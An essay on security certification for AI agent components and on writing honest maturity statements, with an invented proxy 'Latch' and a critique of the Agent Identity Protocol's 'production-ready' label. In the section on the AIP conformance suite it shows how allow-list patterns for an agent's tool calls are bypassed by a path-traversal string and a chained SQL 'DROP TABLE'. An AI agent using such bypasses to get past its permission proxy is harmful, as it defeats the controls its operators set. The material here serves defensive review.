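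This is a proposal about financial institutions, made in a response to a consultation that closed on 22 July 2026. It also depends on the institutions learning about changes. If a model's host updates it without notice, no reassessment will start, so AIUC wants providers to notify their customers. An operator can also run a small set of attacks every night and investigate any change in the results. This could detect a large decline in the agent's resistance within a day, but it would miss many subtler ones.

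Hardware attestation could help establish which configuration ran. A record under TRACE, the new specification for runtime evidence, could let a customer compare the live software and policy with those on the certificate. The record could establish that a hosted model is unchanged only if the model's host also provided evidence.

Certifying individual MCP components would save work because many agents use the same servers. The MCP project's SDK tiers are already in use, but they cover the development kits, not the servers that companies build with them. Some directories give servers a "verified" badge, but TrendAI's analysis found little difference in the number of security issues between servers with the badge and those without it.

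A certificate for an MCP server would have to cover its tool descriptions as well as its code, since both affect what an agent does. A buyer would need to compare the descriptions the server sends today with the certified ones. The official registry could not support that comparison, because it stored no tool definitions when Kraishan examined it. The certifier would have to publish its own copy of the descriptions, or at least a checksum, and the client would have to check the server's descriptions against it every time it connected.

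## How to state the maturity of a release

A volunteer who publishes a permission proxy for agents is unlikely to pay for any of these certificates. Most people who consider installing it have only the developer's own label to go by, such as "alpha", "experimental" or "production-ready", and perhaps a badge. Developers can inform them better with a maturity statement that describes what the release is fit for, the evidence for that, and its limits.

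### What existing labels measure

| Label | What it measures | Who decides | How readers can mistake it for a security claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology readiness level | The environment in which a technology has worked | A panel of experts, or the developers | "Proven in operation" may only mean that nobody attacked it |
| Machine-learning readiness level | The state of the code, data and internal reviews | The organisation's own reviewers | A high level may rest on a security review by colleagues |
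| Research artifact badge | Whether a paper's code is available, runs and gives the same results | A conference committee | Some descriptions of the check use the word "audit" |
| OpenSSF Best Practices badge | How a project develops its software | The project itself | The badge carries the name of a security foundation |
| IETF "experimental" or "standards track" | The kind of specification | The IETF for a published document; the writers for a draft | "Standards track" on a draft looks like an endorsement |

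NASA introduced technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where a system has worked in live operation. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) explain in *RAIL* that in the EU's adaptation for AI, levels 1 to 4 correspond to a laboratory, 5 and 6 to realistic or simulated conditions, and 7 to 9 to the operational environment. But that environment may not include an attacker, so a gateway with a stub in place of its signature check could run at a company for a year and reach level 9. Vasquez and colleagues cite national security case studies in which systems at TRL 9 scored as low as 1 on a scale that also sets minimum standards for areas such as governance and data.

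RAIL uses several language models to rate a project from a written description. It lowers the rating when the description reveals a gap, but missing information leaves the rating unchanged. That is reasonable for a short thesis summary, but it rewards omission in a security release. A developer who admits that the revocation check is a stub could get a lower rating than one who doesn't mention it.

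*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scale to machine learning, with ten levels and a review at the end of each. Code may be quick and messy at Level 1, but it needs unit and integration tests at Level 3, and precise specifications and comprehensive tests at Level 6. A short document called a TRL Card records progress and limitations. A system's level is that of its lowest part, so one stub lowers the level of the whole product. This rule suits security because an attacker needs only one weak part. However, the reviewers are mostly the developers' colleagues, which makes the level a first-party claim.

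Conferences award artifact badges for the code behind a paper. Many use definitions from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and sysartifacts' *Badges* reproduces them. "Available" means that the material is in a public archive. "Functional" means, among other things, that it is documented and complete and can be run. "Results Reproduced" means that another team obtained the paper's main results with the help of this material. At POPL, a conference on programming languages, the publisher adds the badges to papers, so authors can't award them to themselves.

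Even so, readers can overestimate what these badges show. sysartifacts' *Available Badges* describes the check for the Functional badge as an "independent audit", but the committee checks research code against a paper and does not look for vulnerabilities. According to secartifacts, a similar website for security conferences, the Available badge has no correctness requirement. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* specifies a different team with the same experimental setup for Results Reproduced. A team could therefore confirm a defence's results by rerunning the original attacks and seeing them all fail again, without trying any new ones.

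A missing badge is weak evidence too. USENIX required only the availability check for its 2026 security conference and let authors choose whether to apply for the other two. At NDSS 2026, another security conference, 70 of 114 evaluated artifacts earned the Reproduced badge, according to secartifacts' *Results*, but some of the other 44 may not have applied for it.

Code with a results-reproduced badge, the highest level, can still be hard to use. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tried 97 such artifacts from two conferences. About 12% could not be found or lacked key components. Of the rest, 27% required resources that are not easy to get and 22% did not run within an hour. They could reuse the remaining 43. An operator should expect at least as much trouble, since production use demands more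 than a rerun.

Open-source projects award themselves the Best Practices badge of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) by answering a questionnaire. The toolkit for testing AI agents in OpenSSF's entry *agentic-security-harness*, for example, has the "passing" level. The criteria include a free licence, documentation, unique version numbers and a published way to report vulnerabilities. These are useful habits, but OpenSSF warns that no set of practices can guarantee software without vulnerabilities. Its newer Baseline criteria are also about process. Level 3, for instance, requires instructions for verifying who or what produced a release.

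The IETF's terms describe specifications, not programs. The IETF publishes an "experimental" specification as part of research or a trial, while a "standards track" specification is meant to become an internet standard after review. Anyone can write "Standards Track" at the top of a draft. *Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026) has that label, but the IETF's tracker lists no intended status for the draft and classes it as an individual submission. The draft includes the usual notice that people should cite it only as "work in progress", and it was due to expire on 17 September 2026.

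The label "experimental" may refer to something other than a release's security. *Agent Protocols* (2026), a library from aistandardsio at version 0.3.0, is labelled "EXPERIMENTAL" in its README because the specifications behind it may change. A few lines later, the developers call its adapters "production-ready". Both labels may be accurate, since one concerns the specifications and the other the adapters, but they leave a user unsure whether to install the library.

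### The parts of a maturity statement

A useful statement has ten parts:

1. **Version.** Give the release number and commit, and the model version if the software depends on one. Name the repository too, because different projects can share a name. Another IETF draft, for example, is also called *Agent Identity Protocol*.
2. **Intended use.** Describe a user and a setting, and name at least one tempting use that the release is not ready for.
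3. **Threat model.** Include the attackers that the software is not meant to stop.
4. **Property claimed.** Write a sentence that a test could prove false. "The proxy blocks any tool that the policy does not list" qualifies, but "robust protection" does not.
5. **Evidence for each claim, and who produced it.** A test count placed next to a claim about prompt injection suggests a connection that may not exist.
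6. **Stubs.** List every security check that the design includes and the code does not perform.
7. **Known failures.** List the attacks that succeed and the harmless actions that the software blocks, as the Aigis developers do for their ten misses.
8. **What nobody has tested.** Keep this apart from the known failures, because an empty list of failures can mean that the software is good or that nobody looked.
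9. **Support and patch policy.** State which versions get fixes, how quickly, and how many people can publish one.
10. **Date of the next review.** After this date, a reader should assume that the statement is out of date.

Two agent projects show that a precise claim can be short. ap2-conformance tests software that checks whether an AI agent had permission to spend money. Its developers define "conformant" as reproducing the reference implementation's behaviour on 67 checks, and they state that this is not an official certification. The definition also lets a careful reader see a weakness, since a conforming program has to copy any mistake in the reference implementation that the checks cover. *Conformance*, part of the specification for the agent protocol ACGP, forbids developers from basing a conformance claim on a convenience mode for local development.

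### Rewriting a claim

Suppose a developer releases version 0.3 of Latch, an invented proxy that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. All 214 unit tests pass, with 92% line coverage, and none of 560 runs of a fixed set of attacks succeeded. The function that should detect revoked keys is a stub that treats every key as valid. One person maintains Latch, and nobody else has reviewed it. The README makes six claims:

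| Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| "Latch 0.3 is production-ready." | "Latch 0.3 is for trying out tool policies on one developer's computer, with test accounts." |
| "It is thoroughly tested, with 214 passing tests and 92% coverage." | "The maintainer wrote 214 unit tests, which all pass at commit 7ac19e2. They run 92% of the lines, and 61 of them check that Latch refuses something." |
| "Latch stops prompt injection: 0 of 560 attacks succeeded." | "The maintainer ran 20 published attacks 28 times each, and none led to a forbidden tool call. Nobody has yet attacked Latch with knowledge of its design." |
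| "Revoke a stolen key and Latch rejects it instantly." | "Latch 0.3 does not check for revoked keys. If somebody steals a key, delete it from the list of trusted keys and restart Latch." |
| "Latch is actively maintained." | "One person maintains Latch, fixes only the latest release and aims to answer security reports within 14 days. The next review of this statement is due on 1 March 2027." |
| "Enterprise-grade security you can trust." | "Nobody outside the project has reviewed the code." |

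The rewritten first sentence names a setting because "production" can describe both a hobbyist's calendar bot and a bank's payment agent. Whether a setting is acceptable depends on the harm that the revocation stub could cause there. On one computer with test accounts, a stolen key does little damage and the owner can delete it by hand. In a company with 300 agents, an administrator would revoke a stolen key, see no error, and wrongly believe that it no longer worked.

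The 92% coverage includes the stub, and the 8% of the code that never ran during the tests may also matter. If Latch has 2,500 lines, that is 200 lines, which could include the code that handles a damaged policy file. If that code lets calls through when it cannot read the policy, an attacker who can corrupt the file can switch off the protection.

The third sentence originally named an attack that Latch does not stop. Latch only limits what a model can do once it has been fooled. The number also needs context. Even if all 560 runs were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a success rate of about 0.5%.

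On the scale of Lavin and colleagues, Latch is no higher than Level 3, because nobody has demonstrated it in a real application. The maintainer can move to stronger wording as the evidence arrives:

| Stronger wording | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| "Latch rejects a revoked key within one minute" | A working check; tests with revoked keys; a test with the revocation service offline; measurements of the delay |
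| "Latch never permits a call that the policy forbids" | A machine-checked proof about the code that makes the decision, published with its assumptions |
| "Latch withstood attackers who knew its design" | An adaptive attack by outsiders, with the budget, the definition of success and the results |
| "Independently audited" | A public report that names the firm, commit, scope, effort and unresolved findings |
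| "Security fixes within seven days" | A second person who can publish releases, and a record of meeting the deadline |
| "Ready for production in a company's internal help desk" | The revocation check, an audit, an adaptive attack on the whole agent, and a trial in a help desk with measured false alarms and a successful rollback |

The wording in each row is limited to what its evidence can support. For example, the table uses "withstood" instead of "withstands" because the evidence covers one past event, not every future attacker.

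### A real "production-ready" claim

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) is an open specification for identifying agents and controlling their tool calls. Its reference implementation is a proxy, written in Go, that sits between an AI application and an MCP server. In April 2026 the Agent Identity Protocol documentation described this proxy as "stable and production-ready". The page gives the command that runs the unit tests and states that the proxy passes two levels of conformance tests, but it includes no test results, audit report or attack tests.

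The Agent Identity Protocol's conformance suite is the project's own. According to its *Conformance Testing*, the proxy "targets" the Full and Extended levels of specification version v1alpha1, which cover features including lists of permitted tools, argument checks and human approval. Tests of identity tokens, replay attacks and revocation belong to a higher level that was still in development.

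Contributors who add a test must ensure that the Go proxy passes it. This keeps the suite consistent with the reference implementation, but someone who finds a flaw in the proxy cannot add a test that exposes it until the flaw is fixed. The proxy's perfect score is therefore partly a result of this rule.

One of the suite's examples restricts a file-writing tool with the pattern `^/tmp/.*` and the comment "only allows writing to /tmp/". The pattern also matches `/tmp/../etc/passwd`, so it is safe only if the proxy resolves the path first or the tool refuses it. The Agent Identity Protocol FAQ has a similar example for databases, `^SELECT\s+.*`, with the comment "Only SELECT queries", but the pattern also matches `SELECT 1; DROP TABLE customers`. Whether the second statement runs depends on the database server behind the proxy, and the old Postgres reference server would have sent it.

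Other pages by the same developers conflict with the label. They tell readers in the FAQ to use v1alpha2 of the specification for production, but the Agent Identity Protocol changelog lists v1alpha2 as unreleased. The only release in the changelog is 0.1.0, from January 2026. The Agent Identity Protocol roadmap describes that release as a tool for individual developers and makes "production-grade deployments" a goal for version 1.0, due in the last quarter of 2026. Arango Gutierrez, who maintains the Go proxy, describes AIP as "currently in its alpha stage" in an article he co-wrote, *How to secure agentic AI with Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*.

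The project has a close parallel to Latch's revocation stub. On the Agent Identity Protocol architecture page, the developers write that the proxy checks a revocation list on every call and that a revoked agent "fails immediately". Further down, they mark the registry that would publish this list as unfinished. A comparison table in a copy of the project's README, in Ecosyste.ms' *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, lists revocation and filtering of outgoing network traffic as AIP features, but in the FAQ the developers list control of outgoing traffic as planned.

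The developers seem to have described the finished design in the present tense, so a reader can't tell which parts exist, but none of this shows an intention to mislead. They are candid elsewhere. In the FAQ they say that AIP cannot prevent prompt injection, only limit what a hijacked agent can do, and they advise running MCP servers in containers without network access. On the Agent Identity Protocol's contributor page, they invite penetration tests and ask for meaningful test coverage, "not just high percentages".

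A statement that fits the evidence could be short: "Version 0.1.0 blocks tools that your local policy does not list. It is for individual developers. It does not yet verify agents' identities or check for revoked agents, and the servers it starts can still reach the network." A developer who wants to keep a coding assistant from calling `delete_database` could still find this version worth installing.

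### Whether careful statements change what people do

Many people install risky software despite warnings. Arango Gutierrez's article describes how users rushed to install OpenClaw, an AI assistant, while security engineers objected to giving it full access. People also kept downloading the Postgres MCP server despite its deprecation and a warning from its maintainers. These cases don't show how much warnings reduce risky use, because nobody knows how many people would have installed the software without them.

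Developers should therefore use a warning only where the software cannot enforce the limit itself. Latch's stub currently looks like this:

```python
def is_revoked(key_id):
    return False  # TODO: query the revocation list
```

The maintainer could make the missing check impossible to overlook:

```python
def is_revoked(key_id):
    if config.accept_missing_revocation:
        return False
    raise NotImplementedError("Latch 0.3 cannot check for revoked keys")
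```

As long as Latch blocks a call whenever this function raises an error, nobody can use the proxy without first choosing to accept the gap. This safeguard doesn't depend on anyone reading the documentation. Suppose 1,000 people install Latch, and take the following percentages as invented. If the risky behaviour is on by default and 5% read the warning and protect themselves, 950 remain exposed, but if it is off by default and 20% switch it on, 200 are exposed. People may still copy the setting from a tutorial without understanding it, so its name should describe the danger.

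A long list of caveats can also hide the most important one. AIP's developers documented that it does not control network traffic, but a reader who stops at the comparison table in the README will believe that it does. Developers can put the limitation most likely to change a user's decision next to the claim it qualifies, and keep the full statement on a separate page. They can also print a warning during installation for people who never open the README, although nobody will be watching for it in automated builds. The npm registry already supports such warnings for abandoned packages, and OpenSSF recommends marking these packages in the registry as well as in the README.

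A machine-readable status can cover those builds. Latch could ship with a file like this:

```yaml
release: 0.3.0
commit: 7ac19e2
intended_use: local-development
stubs: [key-revocation]
outside_review: none
supported_until: 2027-06-30
next_review: 2027-03-01
```

A company's deployment tool could block any release that lists a stub or has passed its review date. It should also treat a missing field as a failure, because otherwise developers who disclose less would be more likely to pass. The maintainer still writes the file and may forget to update it. Generating the list of stubs from markers in the code would catch some omissions, but it would miss any check that the maintainer never thought to include. This proposal has no track record, so a company that tries it should count how many risky installations it blocks and how often staff override it.

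Unlike long lists, blanket disclaimers give users too little information. Nearly every open-source licence disclaims all warranties, so a one-line stub carries the same disclaimer as a kernel with a machine-checked proof. "Not for production use" is only slightly more informative. If every project uses it, users learn to ignore it, and a careful project gains nothing from its extra work. The EU's rule on unfinished software will at least require a test version to carry a visible sign that it does not comply, but the sign will not show which check is missing.

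The hardest objection to modest labels is that they may put people off defences that would help them. Suppose 100 teams each face one serious attack, which succeeds 20% of the time without Latch and 5% of the time with it. If 80 teams install Latch when it is labelled "production-ready", the expected number of successful attacks is $80 \times 0.05 + 20 \times 0.20 = 8$. If only 50 install it under a modest label, the expected number is $50 \times 0.05 + 50 \times 0.20 = 12.5$. On these invented figures, the exaggerated label prevents an average of 4.5 successful attacks.

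But teams that believe the exaggerated label may also connect their agents to payroll or customer records, which they would otherwise have kept separate. If this multiplies the harm of each successful attack on a Latch user by $m$, the total harm is $4m + 4$, compared with 12.5 for the modest label. The exaggeration does more harm than good once $m$ exceeds about 2.1. Access to payroll instead of test accounts could easily multiply the harm by more than that.

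Developers can avoid much of this trade-off by recommending the uses that the evidence supports. Latch's maintainer could write, "If your coding agent runs with no proxy today, Latch will block the tools you don't list. Keep the agent's permissions as narrow as they are now." This wording gives a hesitant team a reason to install Latch without suggesting that the team can now connect the agent to payroll.
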